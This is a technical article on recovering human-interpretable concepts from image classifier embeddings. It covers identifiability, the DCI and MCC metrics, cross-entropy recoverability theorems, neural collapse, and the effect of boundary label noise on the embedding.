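# Recovering human-interpretable concepts from classifier embeddings under label noise and correlated attributes

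## Classifier embeddings, concepts and what counts as recovery

A neural network image classifier has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called the embedding, and a single linear layer, which turns the embedding into a probability for each class. To understand why a classifier gave a particular answer, people often look for concepts in the embedding, such as a direction along which objects go from blue to red or from facing left to facing right. They sometimes find named attributes and sometimes blends of them, depending on the data and on how training shaped the embedding. Real data complicate this search because labels are often wrong near the boundary between classes and attributes tend to occur together.

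*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which ResNet50, a widely used image network, misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Splitting the embedding into concepts pointed to darkness as a reason, and inspecting the jack-o'-lantern pictures confirmed that most have dark backgrounds. If the method had returned a direction that mixed darkness with something else, such as the colour orange, nobody could have concluded that darkness was a reason.

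### From image to class probabilities

Write $x$ for an image and $f$ for the encoder, so that $e = f(x)$ is the embedding, a vector of $K$ numbers. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$. The softmax function turns the resulting linear scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot e + b_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(w_j \cdot e + b_j)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. Training adjusts the encoder and the linear layer together so as to make the cross-entropy small:

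$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

$N$ is the number of training images, $x_n$ is the $n$-th image and $y_n$ is its label, which may be wrong. An image adds 0 to the sum if the classifier gives its label a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gives the label a probability of 0.5. The amount added grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Colour and shape enter this formula only through the labels, and the embedding enters only through the products $w_c \cdot e$. If we rotate or stretch all the embeddings with an invertible matrix and apply its inverse transpose to the weight vectors, every probability stays the same. The loss therefore gives us no reason to expect any single coordinate of $e$ to mean something by itself.

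That is one reason to look for directions instead of coordinates. A concept direction is a vector $m$ in embedding space, and its dot product $m \cdot e$ with an image's embedding $e$ is the image's score for that concept. If the rows of a matrix $M$ are several such directions, $Me$ lists the image's scores for all of those concepts.

### The recovery problem

To say whether the directions are right, one needs a right answer to compare them with. Leemann and colleagues set the problem up as follows. A vector $z$ of $K$ factors (an object's orientation, its colour and so on) generates each image through some unknown process $g$, so that $x = g(z)$. Suppose that the embedding is a linear mixture of those factors, $e = Dz$, where the matrix $D$ has full rank, meaning that the mixing loses nothing. A method looks at embeddings and outputs a matrix $M$. It succeeds if

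$$Me = PSz$$

for every possible $z$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only reorders, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which only rescales. Each score then follows exactly one factor, and each factor has a score of its own. Order and scale stay free because nothing in the embeddings could settle whether colour comes before orientation, or in what units to measure either.

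Two factors are enough to show the difficulty. Let $z_1$ be orientation, with $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right, and let $z_2$ be colour, with $-1$ for blue and $+1$ for red. Take

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad e_2 = z_1 - z_2.$$

The first coordinate, $e_1$, is 2 for a red object facing right, $-2$ for a blue object facing left, and 0 for everything else. When $e_1$ is 0, the object could be red and left-facing or blue and right-facing, so $e_1$ alone doesn't determine its colour or its orientation. The second coordinate is ambiguous in the same way when it is 0. The embedding still preserves both attributes, because half the sum of the two coordinates is the orientation and half their difference is the colour.

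Anyone who knows $D$ can invert it to recover $z$. But a method without concept labels has only $e$, and because $e = Dz = (DA^{-1})(Az)$ for any invertible matrix $A$, the blended factors $Az$ explain the embeddings just as well as the real ones. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they make. Independent component analysis (ICA), for instance, assumes that the factors are statistically independent.

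The assumption $e = Dz$ is strong. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real encoders store some factors non-linearly, which usually makes a perfect score impossible. Embeddings can also have more coordinates than there are factors of interest, in which case $M$ has more columns than rows. In their classifier experiment, $M$ has four rows and six columns.

### Present, linear, findable

People who say that a network "represents" colour may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims come apart.

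The weakest claim is that some predictor, however complicated, can work out the colour from the embedding. A sufficiently powerful predictor can also do this from the raw pixels. A stronger claim is that the information is there linearly, so that a weighted sum of coordinates is enough. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) measures the gap between the two by plotting a predictor's error against its complexity. Its "informativeness" score records how well the best predictor does, and its "explicitness" score records how little complexity that takes. On images of a robot arm, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild its input) with 10 coordinates scored 0.99 for informativeness but only 0.72 for explicitness. With 500 coordinates, the scores were 1.0 and 0.93. Both embeddings contained almost all the information, but it was much easier to extract from the larger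 one.

The remaining claim is that a method can find the right directions without labels identifying the red images, which depends on the method as well as the embedding. The two-factor example passes the first two tests perfectly but doesn't establish whether a method can do this.

Theorists make the same distinction by what a guarantee leaves undetermined. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, separate recovery up to permutation and rescaling from recovery up to an affine map, which is an invertible linear mixture plus a constant shift. Below, "identifiable" means that, under stated assumptions, the method is guaranteed to return the true factors up to order and scale. "Linear recoverability" means recovery up to an affine map, with the mixture unknown. Some theorems establish linear recoverability for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, but the factors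 still have to be unmixed. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, state that ordinary training does not guarantee representations that recover the true factors up to permutation. They propose training the network as usual and then running linear ICA on its representations.

### Why test on known factors

Leemann and colleagues argue for judging methods on artificial images whose factors are known, even though the factors are unknown in most applications, because a method that cannot recover known factors gives no indication of being reliable elsewhere. The two-factor example strengthens this argument. People commonly interpret a direction by sorting images along it and looking at the extremes. Sorting by $e_1$ puts red objects facing right at one end and blue objects facing left at the other. Both ends look coherent,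 so an observer could easily name the direction without noticing that it blends color and orientation. Checking the direction against the known factors reveals the blend. However, a method that passes on simple rendered scenes may still fail on photographs.

Recovery arguably should not be judged against the true factors at all. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A method that returns all four is right, and so is one that returns only temperature and current. Which list is better depends on the task and cannot be determined from the embedding. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a related point about estimating treatment effects.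 An analyst who must adjust for two background variables can leave them mixed together in the representation, provided the mixing is invertible, because the adjustment needs them only jointly.

A good recovery score also doesn't guarantee that a feature can be used to change one concept without affecting others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) extracted features from language models using sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and domain. Most of the features responded to a single concept. They then pushed the network's internal activity along the best feature for each concept and measured what changed. For one type of feature in the smaller model, the intended effect averaged about 0.3 times the combined effect on unrelated concepts.

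Given these objections, the criterion still applies, but to fewer cases. Someone who adjusts for colour and orientation jointly does not need to separate them, but separation is necessary for telling a user that the classifier reacted to the darkness and not to the orange.

### DCI

The score that Leemann and colleagues mainly rely on comes from a framework called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They use the disentanglement part, and "DCI" below means that part. As Eastwood and colleagues set it out, the calculation starts by training one predictor per factor, with the recovered scores as inputs. Each predictor yields importance weights: $R_{ij}$ is the share of score $i$ in predicting factor $j$, so each column of $R$ adds up to 1. Dividing each row by its own sum gives proportions $P_{ij}$, and the entropy of a row shows how widely that score spreads over the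 factors:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

A score that helps predict only one factor gets $D_i = 1$, and a score that helps predict all factors equally gets 0. The final number is the average of $D_i$ over the rows, weighted by each row's share of the total importance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that trains the predictors on 10,000 images and tests them on 5,000.

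Suppose there are two factors and the importance matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each row has an entropy of 0.47, so DCI is only 0.53, even though most people would call these directions nearly right. A DCI of 0.6 is therefore a better result than it looks. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, consider this a flaw. They construct a representation that meets their criterion for disentanglement but scores only 0.6, because small leftover weights spread evenly over the other factors raise the entropy.

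DCI can also score a representation too highly. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with independent factors and enough data, a representation that keeps some factors perfectly and drops the others can still score 1. The dropped factors have no importance, so they don't count in the weighted average.

### MCC

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is simpler. Compute the absolute correlation between every true factor and every recovered score, pair each factor with a different score so that the total is as large as possible, and take the average over the $K$ pairs:

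$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| \text{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)}) \right|$$

Here $\hat z$ is the vector of recovered scores and $\pi$ is the pairing. If there are more scores than factors, the extra scores are left unmatched, as in the definition used in *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes. Suppose one score has a correlation of 0.8 with orientation and 0.6 with colour, and another has a correlation of 0 with orientation and 1 with colour. The best pairing matches the first score to orientation and the second to colour, so MCC is the mean of 0.8 and 1, which is 0.9.

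The two measures can give very different results for the same directions. The table shows both for three pairs of scores, calculated using factors of equal variance and, for DCI, the absolute weights of linear predictors.

| Recovered scores | DCI | MCC, factors uncorrelated | MCC, factors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $0.5z_1 + z_2$ | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
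| $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The middle row is one case of a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive. The two MCC columns have the same mixing and differ only in the correlation between the factors, yet the score rises from 0.89 to a value that most readers would take for success. The last row shows that correlation can also lower the score.

MCC has a separate weakness when few images are labelled, because the matching step can pick out chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues computed it on pure noise, with half as many scores as samples and as many scores as factors, and got 0.83. An embedding with hundreds of coordinates and a few hundred annotated images is well within the range where chance can inflate MCC. They recommend reporting the MCC of a random encoder.

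### Fitting on correlated data, scoring on uncorrelated data

If red objects usually face right, a direction that follows colour also predicts orientation fairly well, and it is hard to distinguish a direction for colour alone from one that mixes colour and orientation using any score computed on those same images. This effect can be large. Yao and colleagues trained a representation to capture only one of three causally related variables. It explained 99.8% of the variance of that variable, but also 75% and 80% of the variance of the other two.

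Leemann and colleagues therefore train the encoder and fit the directions on correlated images, then compute the scores on images in which the factors vary independently. The method still has to cope with the correlation during training, but the correlation no longer hides errors in the evaluation. For example, if a direction meant to capture orientation also responds to colour, the error shows up in the scores because red objects face left as often as right in the evaluation images.

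This needs a dataset that includes every combination of factors. The usual choice is Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim released in 2018. It contains computer-drawn pictures of a single geometric object in a simple room. Each picture is determined by floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and orientation. Experimenters can make any two of these six factors correlate by resampling the pictures, then use the full set for scoring.

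Because combinations that were rare in training are common in the scoring set, a low score may partly reflect an encoder that handles unfamiliar pictures badly rather than a wrong direction. The procedure also can't be used on ordinary photographs, because their true factors are unknown. Leemann and colleagues therefore could not compute DCI for pictures of birds, and instead compared their directions with attributes from the dataset's annotations, such as a bird's primary colour.

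## What cross-entropy training leaves in the embedding

A method can only recover a factor that training has left in the embedding. Two lines of theory disagree on which factors cross-entropy training leaves there. According to one, the embedding of an ideally trained classifier is a linear mixture of the factors, which is the assumption $e = Dz$ from the recovery problem. According to the other, long training moves the embeddings of all images in a class to the same point, so the embedding holds only the label. Experiments partly support both theories, which disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the labels.

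### When the embedding is a linear mixture of the factors

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove the first result for an idealised source of labelled images. Each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ of length 1. To produce an image, the source picks a class, with every class equally likely, and draws the factors $z$ from a cloud around $v_c$ on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions:

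$$p(z \mid c) \propto \exp(\kappa \, v_c \cdot z)$$

The distribution is roughly a Gaussian on a sphere, and a larger concentration $\kappa$ makes it tighter. A generator then maps each value of $z$ to a different image, $x = g(z)$.

The clouds overlap, so the same $z$ could belong to several classes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\kappa \, v_c \cdot z)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa \, v_j \cdot z)}$$

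This has the same form as the classifier's softmax. Averaged over everything the source could produce, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these true ones for every image. Now take two classes, $c$ and $c'$, and compare the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities in the classifier and in the source. The denominators cancel, which leaves (for a classifier without offsets)

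$$(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot e = \kappa \, (v_c - v_{c'}) \cdot z.$$

Each pair of classes gives one such equation, and the right-hand side is linear in $z$. If the differences between class vectors span all $d$ dimensions, which requires at least $d + 1$ classes, the equations together imply that $e = Dz$ for some unknown invertible matrix $D$. This property is called linear recoverability.

Intuitively, exact probabilities contain much more information than the most likely class alone. Two images may both look most like cats, but if one has a 70% chance of being a cat and the other 95%, the classifier has to give them different embeddings. With enough classes, the full list of probabilities determines where an image lies among the class vectors. Only a linear layer follows the embedding, so the embedding must already encode that position linearly.

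Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, using 1,000 samples generated by a small network. After training each classifier, they fitted a linear map from its embeddings to the true factors and measured $R^2$, the percentage of the factors' variance that the map explained on held-out data.

| Factors | Classes | Shape of each cluster | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | concentration 10 | 99.8 |
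| 10 | 100 | concentration 10 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | concentration 10 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 10 | concentration 10 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 100 | concentration 50 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace (heavy tails) | 85.4 |

Only the last row breaks the theorem's assumptions. The low scores at 20 factors and at concentration 50 must come from the training, since the theorem describes a perfect optimum with unlimited data. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that when clusters are tight, a network can get close to the lowest possible loss with coarse features. The gradients then become much smaller than the noise from batch sampling, and training stalls before the embedding captures the finer differences. They think something similar happens with many factors, where a few dimensions are enough for a nearly optimal loss.

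They also trained a ResNet18, an image network with a 512-coordinate embedding, to predict the object category in several benchmark datasets, and then decoded other factors from the embedding. On Shapes3D, the decoded values had a correlation of 0.99 with object size and 0.93 with azimuth, the dataset's orientation factor. Decoding from raw pixels gave only 0.21 and 0.04, so the encoder made both factors far easier to decode. On real photographs of a robot arm, the correlations were lower, at 0.83 and 0.71 for the two position factors.

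The true factors are unknown for ordinary ImageNet photographs, so human-annotated attributes were used instead. Linear classifiers on a ResNet50's embeddings predicted most of these attributes better than chance. Darkness and brightness could also be predicted from untrained networks, so finding them in a trained embedding is weak evidence about what training contributes.

All of these decoders learned from known factor values, so they establish only that the factors were linearly present.

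The theorem doesn't explain the Shapes3D result, either. Each Shapes3D image shows the object's category unambiguously, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, and no classifier with finite weights can match them exactly. Object size is also independent of the category, because the dataset contains every combination of factors. Something other than matching graded probabilities must have kept size in the embedding.

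### How many dimensions and classes this takes

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, obtain a similar result without the sphere assumption. They assume that the true class probabilities are $\text{softmax}(W^* z)$, where $W^*$ has one row per class and one column per factor, and they place few restrictions on how the factors are distributed. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the softmax unchanged, so they subtract the average row of $W^*$ from each row. The rank of the resulting matrix, $r$, is the number of linearly independent combinations of factors that affect the label.

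Let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are the classifier's weight vectors. If the embedding has at least $r$ dimensions, every optimal classifier satisfies

$$e = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0,$$

where $A$ has rank $r$. The first part of the embedding is linear in the factors. The second part, $\nu(z)$, has no effect on the classifier's output, so the loss puts no constraint on it. It may be zero, or it may contain other factors in some tangled, non-linear form.

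The embedding is rarely too narrow in practice. Subtracting the average row limits the rank to one less than the number of classes, so $r$ is at most 999 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while ResNet50 has 2,048 coordinates. Having few classes can be a more serious limit. With two classes, $r$ is at most 1, and the theorem guarantees only one weighted sum of the factors, which can be as ambiguous as $e_1$ in the two-factor example.

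Zhou and Klindt prove that when the embedding has fewer than $r$ dimensions, the optimal encoder is non-linear except in special cases. A linear map into too few dimensions must send a line of different factor values to a single point, even if those values should give different probabilities. A non-linear encoder can lose less of this information by bending the space.

Their experiment used eight factors, 64 classes and $r = 8$, and varied the embedding's width from 2 to 10 coordinates. For exponential, Gaussian and spherical factors, they trained a linear encoder and a network with three hidden layers at each width, using the full list of true probabilities as the target. At widths 2, 4 and 6, the non-linear network came closer to the true probabilities than the linear encoder for all three distributions. At widths 8 and 10, both encoders matched them almost exactly. This change between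 widths 6 and 8 agrees with the theorem's threshold, but the experiment compared predicted probabilities and did not measure how badly a narrow embedding distorts the factors.

Two further theorems in the same work give conditions for recovering more than an unknown mixture of the factors. One applies when at most $k$ factors are non-zero in any input and the labels depend on $z$ only through a smaller set of measurements, $A^* z$. If $A^*$ sends no non-zero vector with $2k$ or fewer non-zero entries to zero, then $z$ is the only vector with at most $k$ non-zero entries that fits the linear part of the embedding, even if there are more factors than dimensions. Sparse autoencoders rely on this kind of structure.

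In a simulation with 16 factors and 8 coordinates, an ordinary linear decoder explained about half of the factors' variance, while a sparse decoder that knew $A$ recovered almost all of it. Learning the directions from the embeddings alone was harder, with an MCC of about 0.86 for one active factor per input and lower values for two or three.

The other theorem gives conditions under which single coordinates line up with single factors. The factors and coordinates must be nonnegative and equal in number, and training must produce the smallest embeddings among equally good solutions with the same within-class variance. In simulations, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) encouraged this. Without it, 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90, and with the strongest weight decay, all 10 did. But MCC fell to 0.049 when the researchers gave the factors random signs.

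### Neural collapse

Many classifiers train until they label every training image correctly, and then continue. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens to the embeddings in that late phase and named it neural collapse. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean embedding of the training images with label $c$, and let $\mu$ be the mean of all embeddings, with equally many images per class. The spread within classes and the spread between them are

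$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e_n - \mu_{y_n})(e_n - \mu_{y_n})^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} (\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^\top.$$

The first property of neural collapse is that the within-class variance vanishes in comparison with the between-class variance:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_B)} \to 0$$

The trace adds up the variance over all coordinates, so an NC1 of 0.1 means that the variance within classes is a tenth of the variance between class means. (Some researchers use a variant that weights each direction by its between-class variance.)

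The second property concerns the class means. Measured from $\mu$, they all approach the same length, and the angle between any two of them approaches the value given by

$$\cos(\mu_c - \mu, \; \mu_{c'} - \mu) = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

This is the most even spread possible. Two class means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. Each weight vector $w_c$ also comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.

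Complete collapse would erase every factor that the label does not determine. For example, if a shape classifier gives all cubes the embedding $\mu_{\text{cube}}$, every concept direction $m$ gives red and blue cubes the same score, $m \cdot \mu_{\text{cube}}$. Neither concept labels nor a non-linear method would help separate them, because their embeddings would be identical. The embedding would predict colour only as well as shape alone does.

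An attribute does survive if the labels specify it. With the four classes red-left, red-right, blue-left and blue-right, the class means differ in colour and in orientation, and a linear predictor can recover both. But because the class means are evenly spread, the distances between them don't show which classes are alike. Red-left is exactly as far from red-right as from blue-right. This symmetry has consequences for ICA.

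The usual explanation for collapse uses a simplified model in which the embedding of each training image can take any value, so the best arrangement depends only on the labels. One objection is that a real encoder has to compute the embedding from the image, and similar images should get similar embeddings. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, answer this objection for deep ResNets and transformers trained with a penalty on the weights. Each block in these networks adds a correction to its input.

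The proof constructs a network in which successive groups of blocks move one training image at a time towards its ideal position. If more blocks share a movement, each needs smaller weights, and the total penalty falls in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks. A deep enough network can therefore place the training images almost anywhere with almost no penalty, so every global optimum is nearly collapsed, and the remaining distance from collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For blocks with two linear layers, the proof also requires the penalty to weaken as the network gets deeper. The theorem describes the best possible solution on the training images. Training may not reach that solution, and the result may not hold for new images.

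### How complete the collapse is in practice

Under cross-entropy alone, collapse can remain far from complete. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on handwritten digits. The network labelled every training image correctly from epoch 10, but NC1 stayed above 0.076 for all 600 epochs. In a separate run, NC1 fell below 0.01 only after Rupa replaced cross-entropy with squared error. With squared error, too strong a weight decay still held NC1 at about 0.03. These networks were small, and others may collapse further. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs and found more complete collapse in the deeper ones.

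A within-class variance of a few per cent could be noise, or it could still contain attributes. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this directly using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The embeddings formed five clusters with evenly spread means, as collapse predicts, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster.

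To measure how much information remained, they reduced each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, a non-linear method that keeps neighbouring points together, and automatically split it into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict these groups. After they matched the groups to class names in the most favourable way, the classifier sorted 93% of the test images correctly into the ten original classes, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

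The last step was linear, so the distinction between airplanes and dogs was linearly encoded in the embedding, even though training on the labels did not require it. Finding it without labels required a non-linear step and the knowledge that each cluster contained two groups.

Airplanes and dogs look very different, which made the test easy. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar classes, bicycles and motorcycles blended into each other, as did crabs and lobsters. Buses and trains remained separate from bicycles. Training on random groupings of the same classes left much clearer separations. The structure also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design. Subtle attributes within a class may therefore be harder to recover than the 93% suggests.

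It is also unclear how far collapse extends beyond the training images. Yang and colleagues cite two studies: Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) concluded that collapse occurs only on training images, while Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that it carries over to test images and even to new classes. The 93% was measured on test images, so any collapse there did not remove the difference between the merged classes. If Hui and colleagues are right, held-out images would be better for finding concepts, because they should keep more of their within-class variation.

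### Why the two theories differ, and which factors survive

The recovery theorems apply to a model that minimises the average loss over everything the source could produce, where the same $z$ occurs with different labels. Súkeník and colleagues minimise the loss on a finite training set in which every image is unique and has one label. They do not expect collapse when identical inputs have different labels, as in language modelling, where the same words can have many continuations.

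Let $s$ be a classifier's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog", so that the predicted probability of a cat is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Suppose 73% of the images of one kind are cats. Their average loss is lowest at $s = 1$, where it is 0.58, and rises to 0.86 at $s = 3$. For another kind, of which 95% are cats, the loss is lowest at $s = 3$. The embedding therefore has to keep the two kinds apart, at distances that reflect their probabilities.

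Now suppose the training set contains one image of each kind, both labelled "cat". For the first image, the loss is 0.31 at $s = 1$ and 0.05 at $s = 3$, so training pushes its score up to 3 and beyond, and it does the same for the second image. Nothing in the loss preserves the difference between them, and once a penalty on the weights limits how large the scores can get, the best solution gives both images the same embedding.

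The same data can lead towards either outcome, depending on how closely the network fits individual labels. A network that stops training early should probably stay nearer to the graded probabilities, while one that trains far beyond perfect accuracy should move towards collapse. The drop in $R^2$ from 99.8 to 65.5 is consistent with this, since at concentration 50 classes overlap less and more labels are nearly certain. Wrong labels near a class boundary make the true probabilities more graded, but a network can also memorise them.

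The two accounts make different predictions for three kinds of factor.

| Factor's relation to the label | Recovery theorems | Complete collapse | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the class probabilities gradually | kept, in an unknown linear mixture if enough classes depend on it | erased within each class | $R^2$ of 99.8% in a matched simulation, 65.5% with tight clusters |
| Fixed by the label | not covered, because probabilities are 0 or 1 | kept in the class means | merged CIFAR-10 labels form five clusters |
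| Has no effect on the label | no guarantee | erased | correlation of 0.99 for object size in Shapes3D; merged classes still separable |

The last row matters most for explaining a classifier, because its labels seldom name attributes such as darkness. Neither theory gives a reason to expect these attributes in the embedding, but they often appear there in the experiments. The way training proceeds may partly explain this. Yang and colleagues observed that embeddings grouped first by visual content and only later by label, and that the earlier grouping never fully disappeared.

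They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated Gaussian clusters that share two labels. Gradient descent aligns the hidden units with the centres of the clusters more than with the noise in individual examples, so two clusters with the same label keep distinct embeddings. The proof depends on the clusters being far apart in the input, so it does not cover an attribute that changes an image only slightly.

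## Label noise near the decision boundary

People who sort photographs of cars into "facing left" and "facing right" rarely disagree about a car seen from the side, but their labels are close to random when the car points almost straight at the camera. Such errors are boundary noise, which becomes more likely as an input nears the boundary between classes. Under uniform label noise, every input has the same chance of a wrong label, as when a faulty script flips 10% of labels at random. Even when both kinds of noise produce the same share of wrong labels, the embedding that minimises cross-entropy is different.

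### The best score for one factor

Let $t$ be a car's orientation, from $-1$ (fully left) to 1 (fully right), with the true boundary at 0. Let $p$ be the probability that a car with orientation $t$ has the label "right", and let $s$ be the classifier's score for "right" minus its score for "left". As in the example of cats and dogs, the predicted probability is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The expected loss on such cars, and its slope, are

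$$\ell(s) = -p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p) \log(1 - \sigma(s)), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{ds} = \sigma(s) - p.$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(s) = p$, which gives the best score:

$$s^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With clean labels, $p$ is 1 for every right-facing car. As with the two cat images, the loss keeps falling as the score $s$ grows, so $s$ rises until weight decay or the end of training stops it. A car at $t = 0.1$ can get the same score as a car at $t = 1$.

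With uniform noise at a rate of 0.1, $p$ is 0.9 everywhere on the right and 0.1 everywhere on the left, so the best score takes only two values, $\log 9$ and $-\log 9$, or about 2.2 and $-2.2$. This noise makes the score finite, but the score still doesn't depend on how far the car has turned.

For boundary noise, take $p = \sigma(t/0.25)$. The log-odds of $\sigma(u)$ are simply $u$, so the best score is $4t$.

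| Labels | Best score at $t = 0.1$ | at $t = 0.5$ | at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no finite optimum | no finite optimum | no finite optimum |
| Uniform noise, rate 0.1 | 2.2 (probability 0.90) | 2.2 (0.90) | 2.2 (0.90) |
| Boundary noise | 0.4 (0.60) | 2 (0.88) | 4 (0.98) |

If orientations are spread evenly from $-1$ to 1, this boundary noise makes about 17% of the labels wrong. The best score that uses only the sign of $t$ has an average loss of 0.45. The score $4t$, which also uses the size of $t$, lowers the loss to 0.38.

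Because the score is linear in the embedding, a classifier that reaches the optimum must have an embedding whose projection onto the difference between its two weight vectors rises in proportion to $t$. Boundary noise can therefore make the embedding encode the factor's magnitude as well as which side of the boundary it falls on. This is a calculation about the population optimum, the best score for an unlimited supply of images with freshly drawn labels, and not an experimental result. A network trained on a finite dataset may not reach this optimum.

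The result also depends on how the error rate falls with distance from the boundary. If 30% of the labels are wrong in a narrow band around the boundary and none are wrong outside it, the best score is again a step function. If the error rate falls smoothly but doesn't follow the logistic curve, the score still rises with $t$, but not linearly.

An experiment with a different source of uncertainty supports the idea. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent networks to report which side of several lines a hidden point in the plane lay on, given a stream of noisy measurements of the point. The labels were always right, but a point near a line can produce measurements on either side of it, so the correct probability is graded, as it is under boundary noise. With Gaussian noise, this probability follows the cumulative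 normal curve instead of the logistic one. The log-odds are then 1.7, 3.8 and 6.6 at one, two and three standard deviations from the line, so they rise almost linearly at first and more steeply further out.

They prove that an optimal classifier's internal state must encode an estimate of the point's position, provided that the noise is not zero and the lines' directions span the space, which requires at least as many lines as dimensions. Without noise, the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, so the distance from each line may not be recoverable. In the trained networks, a linear decoder fitted on three quadrants of the plane predicted positions in the fourth with a median $r^2$ of 0.96. Networks trained with more noise classified less accurately during training, but positions in the unseen quadrant were easier to decode from them. However, the noise was redrawn on every trial, so the networks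 had no fixed wrong labels to memorise.

### Several attributes

Suppose there are several factors $z_i$, and that each one has a noisy binary attribute $c_i$, equal to $-1$ or $+1$, with probability $\sigma(\beta_i c_i z_i)$. A larger $\beta_i$ means a narrower band of doubtful cases. If the errors are independent and every combination of attributes is a class of its own, the probability of class $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ is

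$$p(c \mid z) = \prod_i \sigma(\beta_i c_i z_i) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta_i c_i z_i / 2}}{e^{\beta_i z_i / 2} + e^{-\beta_i z_i / 2}}$$

$$= \frac{\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i c_i z_i\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i c'_i z_i\right)}.$$

Multiplying out the denominators in the first line gives the sum in the second, with one term per class. The class probabilities are therefore exactly a softmax of linear functions of the factors. Zhou and Klindt prove that, under this condition, the part of an optimal embedding that affects the output is linear in the factors.

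The class vectors have entries $\pm\beta_i/2$, so with two attributes they are the corners of a rectangle. Red-left is closer to red-right, which shares its colour, than to blue-right, which shares neither attribute. Under neural collapse, all classes are equally far apart. Uniform noise, which replaces a label with a random other class, also makes them equally far apart, because all the wrong classes are equally likely. So the geometry of the classes, too, depends on which mistakes the annotators make.

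The derivation fails if different classes depend on different attributes. Take a decision tree that first asks about colour ($z_1$). For red objects it then asks about orientation ($z_2$), and for blue objects about size ($z_3$). Let every decision be noisy in the same way, with the same $\beta$. Comparing the two red classes gives a log-ratio of $\beta z_2$, and comparing the two blue classes gives $\beta z_3$. Both are linear. But comparing red-right with blue-large gives

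$$\log \frac{p(\text{red-right})}{p(\text{blue-large})} = \beta z_1 + \frac{\beta}{2}(z_2 - z_3) + \log\cosh\frac{\beta z_3}{2} - \log\cosh\frac{\beta z_2}{2}.$$

The last two terms are a nonlinear remainder. When every class is a full combination, the denominator for orientation is the same for all classes, so it cancels. In the tree, it appears only in the red classes, so it does not cancel.

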